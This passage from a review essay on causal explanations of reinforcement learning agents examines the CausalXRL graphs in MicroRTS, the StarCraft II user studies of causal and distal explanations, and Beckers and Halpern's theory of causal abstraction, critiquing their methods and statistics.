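The models are Bayesian additive regression trees, which add the predictions of many small decision trees and produce a range of plausible effects. The program would draw a negative arrow for a pair if the range ran from −1.2 to −0.3, but no arrow if it ran from −0.9 to 0.2, because that range includes zero.

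A global graph summarises all the recorded games. A local graph applies the same trained models to one situation and adds a strength to each arrow. In one local graph, more barracks for the agent's side, blue, lead to more blue Ranged units, which lead to fewer red Heavy units. This suggests a plan of building barracks and then Ranged units to hold back the enemy. In the game that followed, a new Ranged unit did destroy a red Heavy.

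These arrows reflect both the rules of the game and the habits of both players. Barracks lead to soldiers because the rules allow barracks to produce them. The graph also contains a negative arrow from blue Heavy units to blue Ranged units. No rule makes one remove the other, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the arrow as a trade-off in what the agent chooses to produce. They describe the graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning. A user cannot tell from the graph alone which arrows would still hold for a different agent.

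The printed method also leaves out an obvious cause. It predicts the change in the number of Heavy units without using their current number as an input. Suppose each Heavy has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step, so that a side with ten loses one on average and a side with two loses 0.2. If sides with many Heavy units usually have many Ranged units as well, a model given only the number of Ranged units will attribute the larger losses to them and draw a negative arrow from Ranged to Heavy. Yu and colleagues avoid this error by holding the current value of every variable fixed.

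Zhang and colleagues checked how the global graph changes with the width of the interval. Widening it from 90 to 95 per cent removed five arrows, including two that reflect rules of the game, that red barracks produce red Heavy units and that blue bases produce blue workers. The base arrow may have disappeared because the number of bases rarely changes, which would leave little evidence of what a base does. Widening the interval to 99 per cent removed three more arrows, including those between blue Heavy and blue Ranged units in both directions. The graph at the standard setting of 95 per cent therefore omits some of the game's basic rules but includes a trade-off between Heavy and Ranged units that is absent at 99 per cent. An arrow that remains at 99 per cent has stronger statistical support, but a hidden common cause could produce such an arrow too.

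### Predictions and running times

To check whether CausalXRL reflects what agents do, Zhang and colleagues used it to predict the agents' actions in four environments. They added the action to the graph as a variable and predicted it from its direct causes, giving more weight to causes with stronger arrows. They also compared how long the program and two standard causal discovery methods, PC and FCI, took to build the global graph.

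| Environment | Variables | Accuracy: linear model | Accuracy: decision tree | Accuracy: CausalXRL | Time: PC | Time: FCI | Time: CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

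The decision tree is more accurate in CartPole, the simplest environment, and CausalXRL is more accurate in the other three, by 5.7 percentage points in MicroRTS-Lite. CausalXRL's advantage may have little to do with causation, because it combines many trees, which usually predict better than a single tree. A fairer comparison would give the same kind of model all the state variables and no causal graph. Zhang and colleagues also tested only cases where the graph contained at least one cause of the action, and they do not report how many cases this excluded. The MicroRTS graphs they present as explanations contain no action, so the accuracy figures apply to a different kind of graph.

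The speed advantage is large, but it does not apply to the method of Yu and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues did not time. Zhang and colleagues argue that the tests in such methods become extremely slow as the number of variables grows. That is true of PC, which may have to try many sets of variables to hold fixed for each pair. But Yu and colleagues run only one test per possible link, so the number of tests grows with the square of the number of variables, as does the number of models in CausalXRL. Part of the gain over FCI comes from CausalXRL's stronger assumption that there are no hidden common causes, which FCI allows for.

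Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly each method produced a graph, but not whether the graph was correct. Other recent work has similar gaps. In one experiment, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to predict the next state and measures how sensitive its predictions are to each variable. The resulting explanations varied 82 per cent less than random ones, but a method that always gave the same wrong answer would vary even less. *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* learns a causal model of a simulated mobile network and reports that the model closely matches how the network behaves, but, as with a surrogate policy, a model can predict behaviour closely and still have the wrong causes.

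### Hidden common causes

Both methods can draw false arrows if an unmeasured variable affects two measured ones, as the injury did in the hockey example. Zhang and colleagues justify their estimates by assuming that the chosen variables include everything relevant. This is doubtful in MicroRTS, where the full state has 27 features for each of 256 squares, or 6,912 numbers, and counts of units omit their positions and health. Suppose enemy soldiers approach the agent's base, the agent responds by producing Ranged units, and the enemy then kills several workers. The counts show workers disappearing after Ranged units become numerous, so the program might draw a negative arrow from Ranged units to workers. The real cause is the enemy's position, which the causal model omits even though the agent can observe it.

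Schulte and Poupart's guarantee for data from an agent's own experience does not apply here, because it requires the causal model to have the same observations as the agent. Reducing the agent's observations from thousands of numbers to 14 can leave the model without information that influenced the agent's actions.

Adding variables would reduce this problem but make the tests slower and the graph harder to read. The time variable is one compromise. Zhang and colleagues include it when they train the models, because many things happen at similar stages of a game, but hide it from the local graphs so that users don't misinterpret it.

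### What an agent's habits conceal

An agent that has learned a good strategy repeats it, so its behaviour is poor evidence about causes. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) demonstrates this with two agents in a T-shaped maze. A reward pill lay at the left or right end, and the floor was grass or sand. In the ordinary maze, the type of floor always indicated which side the pill was on. Agent A trained only in that version, while agent B trained with every combination of floor and side.

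In the ordinary maze, both agents went left with a probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left. The researchers then moved the pill without changing the floor to match. The probability stayed at 0.996 for agent B but fell to 0.536 for agent A. Agent A did hardly better than chance because it had learned to follow the floor.

No number of ordinary records could have shown this. The rule that Yu and colleagues use would find no cause at all, because given either the floor or the pill's position, the other does not help predict where the agent will go. Their method tests for causes of the next state, not of the agent's choice, but the same thing would happen with any two causes that always change together.

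Such data violate the faithfulness assumption, as do data from an agent that never varies its number of workers. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that violations are extremely unlikely. That may be reasonable for a system whose numbers arise by chance, but training tends to make an agent's behaviour regular, so near-violations are likely to be common.

The remedy is to make the agent take actions or face situations that it would not have by itself. *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) gives the example of a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A program that only observed the robot might conclude that it can deliver only blue crates. The paper's system instead queries the agent about situations that the system chooses, which could include a crate of another colour.

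*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) learns a causal model from data, so nobody has to draw a graph. The method adds a small random amount to each action before the agent carries it out, and records how the total reward changes. Nothing in the environment influences the random amounts, so if larger rewards consistently follow a certain kind of change, the change must have caused them. The resulting model is very small, with one variable for the total reward and another that summarises the states and actions that influence it most.

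The method found a bias in an agent that had learned to swing a pendulum upright. The task is symmetrical, but the agent earned more reward when it swung clockwise. Another agent let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the model correctly predicted that pushing harder in one direction would prevent this. In simulated table tennis, the method linked low rewards to the robot arm swinging forward too early. These explanations concern why a policy succeeds or fails overall, so they do not explain why an agent took a particular action.

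Small changes also reveal only what happens close to the agent's usual behaviour. They work for a motor that can push slightly harder, but an agent that never builds workers needs a larger change. One option is to reward exploration, as *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) does. It reports worse performance without the curiosity reward. *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge* (2024) proves that using the causal graph to guide exploration can reduce errors in the learned model. The benefit depends on the graph being sparse, because the method is no different from ordinary exploration if everything affects everything else.

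Rewarding the agent for exploring would change the behaviour to be explained. It would be better to have a separate program explore and to learn the graph from its records. Yu and colleagues' theorem implies that these records should reveal the same causes, and more reliably if they cover more of the game. The graph would then contain the arrow from workers to money. But it would describe the game rather than the agent, so a user could no longer infer from a missing arrow that the agent had neglected something.

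### Variables that people still have to choose

Both methods still need someone who knows the environment to choose the variables. Yu and colleagues chose the six variables in Build-Marine, and experts chose the unit counts in MicroRTS. Both papers list this as a limitation. Choosing variables is less demanding than drawing the whole graph, but it determines which causes an explanation can mention.

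*Variable-Agnostic Causal Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that methods often assume someone has already divided the environment into causal variables. It avoids this assumption by using important observation-action pairs as the graph's nodes. This helps an agent explore, but an arrow between two pairs does not show which features connect them. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses no causal model of the environment. It shapes how concepts inside a neural network affect its output, but still needs labels for those concepts.

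### Feedback loops

Many games contain feedback loops. For example, more workers bring in more money, which pays for more workers. If a structural causal model contains a loop, its equations can't be solved one by one in any order.

Dividing time into steps removes the difficulty. Workers affect money at the next step, which affects workers at the step after that, so following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Yu and colleagues use this approach, with arrows only from the current step to the next. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same kind of test to find the causes of rewards, states explicitly that no arrows may point backwards in time or connect variables at the same moment. Ruling out arrows between variables at the same moment is an approximation if a step is long enough for several things to happen in it.

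CausalXRL also estimates how current levels affect later changes, but its graphs show each variable only once, so loops reappear. In the local graph described earlier, the arrow from blue Ranged to blue Heavy units has a strength of −0.88, and the reverse arrow has a strength of −0.55. One of the experts who tried the system at first thought these arrows contradicted each other. The loop is easier to follow when spread out over time. More Ranged units now mean fewer new Heavy units, and fewer Heavy units later mean more new Ranged units. The two negative effects therefore reinforce an early lead in either type of unit, and the agent tends to specialise in one.

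Some methods delete loops instead. *CausalPlan* (2025) learns how states and previous actions influence an agent's next action. It compares the two arrows in each loop and removes the weaker one. Here that would leave only the arrow from Ranged to Heavy units, so a user would see a one-way effect rather than a trade-off.

Keeping the loops creates a problem for the explanations of Madumal and colleagues, which follow arrows until they reach a variable with no outgoing arrows. A loop contains no such variable, so the search could go on forever, and a reward variable in a loop would no longer count as a reward. Kekić and colleagues note that a causal model can still contain loops as long as its equations have exactly one solution for almost any background conditions. The equations x = 10 − 0.5y and y = 10 − 0.5x have one solution, in which both variables are about 6.7. But any two numbers that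 add up to 10 satisfy x = 10 − y and y = 10 − x, so these equations don't determine the values of x and y.

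## What user studies of causal explanations found

People may learn nothing from an explanation even when the causal graph behind it is accurate, so explanations have to be tested with people. Three studies have done this for these methods: the 120-person study of action influence models, the 90-person study of distal explanations, and a study in which eight experienced players used CausalXRL.

### Understanding, satisfaction and trust

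"Quality" means at least three things in these studies. Understanding is what people can correctly work out about the agent, satisfaction is how they feel about the explanation, and trust is how willing they are to rely on the agent. An explanation can improve one without improving the others. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), for example, counterfactual explanations doubled people's scores on a test of agents' strategies but did not make them more satisfied.

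The usual test of understanding is task prediction. Participants watch an agent, with or without explanations, and then predict what it will do next in a new situation. Researchers assume that people predict from a mental model, their own picture of how the agent works, so better predictions indicate a better model. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recommend the test as a quick way to glimpse a mental model. They also advise researchers to ask how confident people are in each prediction and why they made it, to justify the choice of test cases, and to use more than one kind of test. In one experiment they cite, people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or wrong understanding of it.

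Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that the next action may be easy to guess. An agent may also take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so someone who can predict the next one may still have no idea of the overall strategy. The test also restricts what an explanation can contain, because naming the next action gives away the answer.

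Researchers measure satisfaction by asking people to rate statements from 1 to 5. Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system, and they developed a scale to measure it. Both StarCraft II studies report four ratings from this scale: whether people understand, and whether the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete.

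The evidence that this scale works is thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of researchers in explainable artificial intelligence to judge the proposed statements, and most passed. To test whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones, they had eight volunteers rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The bad versions were sparse, with irrelevant details and some false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. (The printed test statistic of 0.455 does not match the reported p-value of under 0.08, but 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) The scale can probably tell a careful explanation from a deliberately poor one, but eight people are too few to show that it can rank two reasonable explanations, which the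 StarCraft II studies required. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is fragmentary or flawed.

Hoffman and colleagues' trust scale works the same way, with statements about whether the system is predictable and reliable and whether one feels safe relying on it. Tim Miller, a co-author of both StarCraft II studies, has since criticised such scales in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) because they record the trust people say they have, which can differ from how they act. More trust is also an improvement only if the system deserves it. Miller recommends experiments with at least two agents, one known to be better than the other, in which participants choose which to rely on and lose something if they choose badly. Good explanations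 should then increase reliance on the better agent and reduce it on the worse one. None of the three studies of causal explanations ran such an experiment.

### The 120-person study

Madumal and colleagues recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups of 30. The first group watched the StarCraft II agent without explanations. The second received relevant-variable explanations, in which participants are told that an action is likely to increase a certain variable. Khan, Poupart and Black published the method for generating these explanations in 2009. The third group received causal explanations from the action influence model. The fourth received causal explanations from a more detailed graph and scored slightly lower than the third.

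A session lasted about 40 minutes and had four parts:

1. Participants learned to recognise the agent's actions from five video clips and had to pass a check before continuing.
2. They watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about any action. Each answer came with a diagram of the relevant part of the graph. After each clip they rated the explanations.
3. They watched eight new 10-second clips and chose what the agent would do next.
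4. They filled in the trust scale.

Participants earned 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong prediction, for a maximum of 16. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would get 8 points, so Madumal and colleagues rescored the test with no points for that answer. The averages changed little, which implies that participants chose "I don't know" fewer than ten times in 960 answers. Halving the rescored averages gives the average number of correct predictions.

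| Explanations | Average score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (out of 8) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | 4.23 | 53% |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 4.47 | 56% |
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.45 | 68% |

People who saw causal explanations made about 1.2 more correct predictions in eight than people who saw none, and about one more than people who saw relevant-variable explanations. In the paper's table of comparisons, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect) is 0.006 for causal explanations against none and 0.034 against relevant-variable explanations. In the running text, these two values appear with the wrong comparisons. The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence, because the interval around the difference between causal explanations and none runs from about 0.5 to 4.3 points, or from a quarter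 of a prediction to just over two.

How impressive these scores are depends on how often a guess would be right, and the paper is unclear about this. It says that participants chose from three options and that the options included "I don't know". That could mean two actions plus "I don't know", in which case a guess is right half the time, or three actions plus "I don't know", in which case it is right a third of the time. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess at random. If c is the share of correct answers and g the chance of guessing correctly, the share they know is

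(c − g) / (1 − g).

If participants had two actions to choose from, the group without explanations knew about 6 per cent of the answers and the causal group knew 36 per cent. If they had three, the figures are 29 and 52 per cent. Causal explanations help under either assumption, but under the first, people learned almost nothing about the agent just by watching it.

The choice of test cases also favoured the causal explanations, because the causal graph could account for the agent's behaviour in all eight tasks. In four tasks, a causal chain from the training clips explained the behaviour, with different values for the variables. Participants could solve the other four by combining chains from different clips. They did only slightly worse on these, which suggests that they had learned more than a list of examples. A fairer sample would include moves that the graph explains badly, since users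 are most likely to ask about those.

Madumal and colleagues found no significant correlation between how many questions people in the causal group asked and how well they did (p = 0.33). If the explanations caused the improvement, one might expect people who asked more questions to do better. The result is weak evidence against the explanations, though, because with 30 people only a fairly strong correlation would reach significance, and confused people may ask more questions.

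### Ratings and trust in the 120-person study

Participants also rated causal explanations higher, though the difference was less clear. The table shows how many points higher the causal group's average ratings were on the five-point scale.

| Statement | Compared with no explanation | p-value | Compared with relevant-variable | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.71 | 0.061 | +0.87 | 0.012 |
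| Sufficient detail | +0.75 | 0.039 | +1.01 | 0.002 |
| Satisfying | +0.63 | 0.082 | +0.74 | 0.029 |
| Understand | +0.33 | 0.497 | +0.40 | 0.316 |

People rated causal explanations significantly higher than relevant-variable explanations for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. They did not report significantly better understanding with causal explanations, although they predicted the agent's behavior better. The only significant difference between causal explanations and no explanation was in the ratings for sufficient detail.

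Every rating gap is larger in the comparison with relevant-variable explanations than in the comparison with no explanations, so people who saw no explanations gave higher ratings than people who saw relevant-variable ones. Those who saw none were presumably rating the short description of the scene that came with each clip. Users also predicted only slightly better with relevant-variable explanations than with none, which makes them a poor baseline. The study also used a reduced version of the original method, with one template, whereas Khan and colleagues had three and a way to contrast actions by their values. Part of the causal explanations' advantage may come from answering "why not" questions at all, whether or not the answers are causal.

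The preference for causal explanations may not hold in other settings either. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), a study outside reinforcement learning, people were less satisfied with causal explanations than with plain descriptions.

None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract suggests otherwise, because it lists trust as one of three measures and then says that causal explanations performed better on "these measures". The introduction and results section report the trust finding correctly. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. Miller later described the second problem. Participants saw only one agent and had no standard for judging its quality, so neither a rise in trust nor the absence of one would show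 whether the explanations worked.

### The 90-person study

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* compared no explanations, causal explanations from the original action influence model, and distal explanations, which add a later action that the current one makes possible. It used three scenarios built with StarCraft II:

- In the adversarial scenario, the agent plays the reduced match from the earlier study.
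- In the rescue scenario, the agent uses an aerial vehicle to find a missing unit and bring it back to base, with an armed unit for protection.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each control part of the map. Together they put up a series of structures that leads to an elite unit, which the participant then has to transport to a base.

Every participant went through all three scenarios and saw a different kind of explanation in each, so 30 people saw each combination. After watching clips and asking questions, they answered four test questions per scenario by choosing one of three actions or "I don't know". In the collaborative scenario, the question was what they themselves would do next, not what the agent would do. These are the shares of correct answers:

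| Scenario | No explanations | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper gives the proportion of correct answers for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario as both 0.53 and 0.50. Its test statistics are consistent with 64 correct answers out of 120, which is 0.53, so 0.50 appears to be a mistake.

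Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios under the paper's main test. They were significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario, where the gap was 31 percentage points. Causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the adversarial scenario, and only under one of the paper's two tests. A test comparing proportions gave p = 0.019, while a t-test gave p = 0.056, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

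The two tests disagree partly because the first treats 120 answers as if they came from 120 people. In fact, 30 people gave four answers each, and someone who understands the agent will probably get several right. If r is the correlation between two answers by the same person, the variance of a group's result is larger than the test assumes by a factor of

1 + 3r.

A correlation of only about 0.14 would be enough to raise the p-value from 0.019 to 0.05. The t-test avoids this problem by using each person's total. (It seems to have another flaw. Its p-values fit a test that matches each person in one group with a person in the other, but within a scenario the groups contain different people and there are no natural pairs.)

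The advantage of distal over causal explanations in the collaborative scenario does not depend on this point. Even if each person's four answers were perfectly correlated, making the factor 4, the p-value would still be about 0.01.

The adversarial scenario partly replicates the 120-person study, with the same research group and the same kind of game. Causal explanations raised the share of correct answers by 15 percentage points in both studies. In the second study, people without explanations scored 38 per cent, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. People without explanations in the 120-person study would also have scored barely above chance if it had offered only two actions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the participants and the clips were different.

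The paper measures satisfaction by counting ratings of 5, the highest possible. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations got a 5 from about 40 to 42 per cent of ratings on each statement, and causal ones from 18 to 23 per cent. In the adversarial scenario, only the difference in sufficient detail was significant (56 against 40 per cent). In the rescue scenario, no difference was significant, and causal explanations got slightly more 5s on three of the four statements. Counting only the 5s discards a lot of information, since a rise from 1 to 4 would not show up.

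### Learning the game or learning the agent

The clearest result of the 90-person study comes from the collaborative scenario, where participants had to choose the action that best supported the agent instead of predicting what the agent would do. The structures had to be built in a particular order. Distal explanations name a later step, so they give people part of that order directly. With a causal explanation, which lists the variables involved, people have to work out the order of the actions themselves.

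This is useful for somebody who has to work with the agent. But a participant who had memorised the build order from a manual might have done equally well without knowing anything about how the agent makes decisions. The paper calls for further research into why distal explanations did so much better here. Distal explanations also use a surrogate tree instead of the structural equations, and the study did not test the two changes separately.

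The 120-person study has a similar ambiguity. Its participants rated their StarCraft II experience at 2.02 out of 5 on average, and the explanations taught them how depots, barracks and army size are linked. Knowing these links makes any sensible player easier to predict. Neither study found a significant correlation between experience and scores, which both papers attribute to how their scenarios differed from the standard game. The paper on the 90-person study also lists general knowledge of such situations as a possible influence on its results.

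An experiment could separate the two kinds of learning by adding a group that studies the causal graph as a description of the game, with no reference to the agent's actions. If that group predicted the agent's actions equally well, the benefit would come from knowing the game. An experiment could also use two agents with different strategies. The "why" answers would be the same for both, so people would have to learn the difference from the clips or the "why not" answers.

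### Participants, exclusions and hand-drawn graphs

Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for testing whether beginners can follow an explanation, but they have little at stake and some rush. Both studies stopped participants who could not identify the agent's actions, and later excluded those who answered too quickly or justified their predictions with gibberish or only a word or two. The 90-person study excluded 16 people this way. The 120-person study does not report how many people it excluded or which groups they were in.

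Excluding participants matters more in the 120-person study because one criterion was the time people spent viewing explanations and answering questions. People without explanations had nothing to view, so this criterion may have removed more careless participants from the groups that saw explanations and raised those groups' averages. In the 90-person study, each participant saw every kind of explanation, so excluding someone removed their answers from all three conditions.

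Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting written justifications to find out whether people reach the right prediction for the right reason. Madumal and colleagues used them to screen out careless participants but report no analysis of the reasoning. Their scoring would give 2 points both to someone who predicted an attack because the army was large and to someone who predicted it because the agent usually attacks.

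All the scenarios in both studies use StarCraft II, though the rescue and collaborative tasks differ considerably from the standard game. The researchers drew every causal graph by hand, so the results show what people can learn from a small graph drawn by someone who knows the environment. They provide little evidence about graphs learned from data, which can contain mistakes such as the false arrow from game time to supply depots. People might learn such mistakes as readily as correct links.

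### Eight experts and CausalXRL

CausalXRL learns its graphs from data. For its user study, Zhang and colleagues recruited eight people through an email list for graduate students. All had more than seven years of experience with real-time strategy games and had played for an average of over 1,000 hours. In sessions over Zoom, they learned the rules of MicroRTS and passed a short quiz. They then watched a game, wrote down the causal links they noticed, and compared these with the global graph that CausalXRL had learned from the same game.

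The experts then took a multiple-choice prediction test. Each expert answered one question with a local causal graph and a different one without it. Without the graph, they could look back at earlier states and see each feature's SHAP value, a version of the Shapley value. All eight answered correctly with the graph, and four did so without it.

Each expert took part in both conditions, so the evidence for the graph's effect comes from those who were right in one condition and wrong in the other. Four were right only with the graph, and none were right only without it. If the graph made no difference, a result at least this one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues do not claim statistical significance and describe the study as exploratory.

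The questions also made the graph especially useful. In the two published examples, the experts had to say which kind of friendly unit an increase in enemy Heavy units would affect first, and how the agent would counter the enemy's plan to build Heavy units, with options such as building a barracks and then Ranged units. They could look for the relevant arrows in the local graph in front of them, so the test partly measured how well they could read a diagram. In the StarCraft II studies, by contrast, participants had to apply what they remembered from earlier explanations.

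The experts gave these average ratings out of 5:

| Statement | Global graph | Local graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Sufficient | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| Confident | – | 4.38 |
| Predictable | – | 4.00 |
| Reliable | – | 4.75 |

The global graph got its lowest rating for sufficient information. One expert wanted it to show the overall direction of each effect, but accepted that a single average could be misleading. The ratings are high, but there are no ratings of the SHAP values to compare them with. The high ratings may also partly reflect politeness, because the experts were talking throughout to an experimenter who may have built the system.

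The last three rows are supposed to measure trust, but the statements are mostly about the explanations. "Reliable", for example, means that the explanations are consistent with the agent's strategies. An expert could agree with that statement about an agent that almost always loses, and would be right not to trust the agent to win.

### Evidence from other researchers

No independent group appears to have published a replication of either StarCraft II study. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other methods.

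*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested explanations based on a world model, a learned model of how the environment behaves. Participants identified the cause of an agent's problem and constructed the reason from lists of objects and verb phrases. The correct answer is harder to guess than one action out of three, and the task tests whether people know the reason as well as the outcome. Participants gave correct answers 65 per cent of the time with explanations and 27 per cent without. Those who saw explanations were also significantly more satisfied.

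The percentages are consistent with 37 people who received explanations and 33 who did not, each answering in four scenarios. The combined test therefore treats several answers from the same person as independent, as the main test in the 90-person study did, but the gap is large enough to remain significant after correcting for this. The result supports the general idea that information about the environment helps people understand an agent, but it does not show that action influence graphs are a good way to present that information. The comparison was again with no explanation.

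Explanations written by people are a tougher baseline. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) used them to evaluate a system that explains the behaviour of simulated self-driving cars. The researchers collected 408 explanations of driving scenarios, discarded 26 that were empty or said things like "I don't know", and had other participants rate the rest for quality and trustworthiness. They examined how people perceived the system's explanations compared with the human ones and how the explanations affected trust in the cars. A similar baseline for the StarCraft II agent would show whether the causal graph helps people more than a few sentences from an experienced player.

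## How abstract an explanation should be

In the 120-person study, the group that saw causal explanations from a more detailed graph scored slightly lower than the group that saw explanations from a simpler one. This result alone doesn't show that explanations should be abstract, because "abstract" can mean several things here, and an explanation can be abstract in one respect and detailed in another.

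### Four ways to leave out detail

Take the StarCraft II agent's decision to build a supply depot. The table shows four choices that someone explaining it has to make.

| What varies | More abstract | More detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The agent has 22 soldiers. | Each of the 22 soldiers has its own position and health. |
| Actions | The agent built a depot. | The agent selected a worker, chose a depot from the menu and clicked on a free spot. |
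| Causal chain | More depots help to destroy more of the enemy. | More depots raise the unit limit, which allows more marines, a larger army and more destruction. |
| Scope | The agent builds up its base first, then trains marines and attacks. | The agent built this depot because it had only one. |

The amount of detail varies most in the choice of variables. CausalXRL, for instance, reduces the 6,912 numbers that describe a MicroRTS state to a few counts of units. Zhang and colleagues point out that raw features can overwhelm people even when each one has a clear meaning, as with the very many features of a simulated humanoid robot.

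An explanation can describe actions as orders, such as "build barracks", or as the single clicks that carry them out. The detailed graph in the 120-person study added these smaller steps, which Madumal and colleagues call atomic actions.

Minimally complete explanations shorten the causal chain by leaving out the middle steps, but they always include the final reward. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), which draws on a survey about the usefulness of six kinds of explanation, instead recommends staying close to the puzzling action. For example, a kitchen robot that surprises someone by driving to the dishwasher would explain that the dishwasher door is closed and that it is going to open it.

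CausalXRL's local and global graphs differ in scope. The global graph covers more but can't show when an average effect doesn't apply.

### The detailed graph against the abstract one

The 120-person study compared two levels of detail, with 30 people in each group. People given the abstract graph averaged 10.90 points out of 16 on the prediction test, and people given the detailed graph averaged 10.20. Madumal and colleagues report the difference as 0.733, which implies that the first average was actually 10.93. The p-value is 0.735, so the study provides almost no evidence that either graph was better.

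The case for the abstract graph rests on a different comparison, between each graph and no explanations. People with the abstract graph scored 2.40 points higher than people with no explanations, a significant difference (p = 0.006). People with the detailed graph scored 1.67 points higher, which was not significant with groups of this size (p = 0.097). But one result can fall below the 0.05 threshold and the other above it even if the two graphs are equally good.

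The interval around the difference in scores between the two graphs runs from −1.1 to 2.6 points. Each correct prediction earned 2 points, so over eight predictions the detailed graph could be better by about half a prediction, or the abstract one by more than one. The interval's width implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points within each group. A study would need roughly 220 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.73 points.

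Madumal and colleagues reject their hypothesis that the abstract graph leads to better predictions. That goes a little too far, since failing to find a difference with 60 people does not show that there isn't one.

Even a clear result would have applied only to predicting the agent's next action, which was the task both groups were given. They probably made these predictions in terms of the same high-level actions they had learned to recognise at the start. Information about single clicks is of little use for predicting high-level actions, but it might help a developer who wants to know why the agent keeps placing depots where they block its own soldiers.

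### When a coarse model is a correct summary

Before asking which level people prefer, one can ask whether the coarse model is right. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, start with a fine causal model, a coarse one, and a function τ that turns each fine state into a coarse state, for example by counting soldiers. A second function, ω, turns each intervention on the fine model into one on the coarse model. The coarse model is a correct summary only if two routes lead to the same place:

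- intervene in the fine model, then coarsen the result
- coarsen the intervention, then carry it out in the coarse model.

In symbols, for every context u and every allowed intervention X ← x,

τ(M_L(u, X ← x)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(X ← x)),

where M_L and M_H are the fine and coarse models and τ_U coarsens the context.

Beckers and Halpern warn against merging variables into a sum when equal sums can lead to different outcomes. MicroRTS provides a simple case. A Light soldier does 2 points of damage per attack and a Heavy does 4, so an army of L Light and H Heavy soldiers that all attack once does

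D = 2L + 4H.

Suppose a coarse model keeps only the size of the army, N = L + H, and predicts the damage as some function f(N).

| Intervention | Intervene, then coarsen | Coarsen, then intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Set L = 3 and H = 0 | N = 3, D = 6 | N = 3, D = f(3) |
| Set L = 0 and H = 3 | N = 3, D = 12 | N = 3, D = f(3) |

Since f(3) cannot be both 6 and 12, no coarse model based on army size alone is correct. The explanation "The agent built a soldier to do more damage" would still be true, but any answer to how much more damage a larger army does would be wrong for at least one of these armies.

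Using total firepower, F = 2L + 4H, as the coarse variable solves the problem, because the damage is then F and both routes give the same result. Keeping a separate count for each type of soldier, as CausalXRL does, also works here. The StarCraft II agent can train only marines, so counting its soldiers doesn't mix different types. But averaging their health could cause the same problem. Twenty soldiers at half health can have the same average as ten healthy and ten nearly dead ones, yet the two groups may fare very differently in battle.

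Whether a summary is correct also depends on which interventions one allows. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups, where voters in the same group respond in the same way to two advertisements. If a campaign can only decide which advertisements to run, a model with three group totals is a correct summary. But changing one particular person's vote has no clear counterpart in that model.

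The same restriction applies to shortening a causal chain. If depots determine army size and army size determines destruction, combining the two equations removes army size from the model. The shorter model still correctly answers "What if there were more depots?", but it can't answer "What if an ambush killed half the army?" because that requires intervening on army size, which is no longer in the model. So a minimally complete explanation can correctly answer one question and still be useless for a follow-up question.

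A coarse model can more easily count as a summary of a detailed one when few interventions are allowed. Beckers and Halpern show that under an earlier definition, called exact transformation, two unrelated models can each count as a summary of the other if each has a single possible context and nobody intervenes. Partly for this reason, they proposed stricter definitions, the strictest of which require agreement for every intervention that one could make on the coarse model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that access to all such interventions is enough to identify an entire causal model. A graph checked only against an agent's ordinary games has passed a much weaker test.

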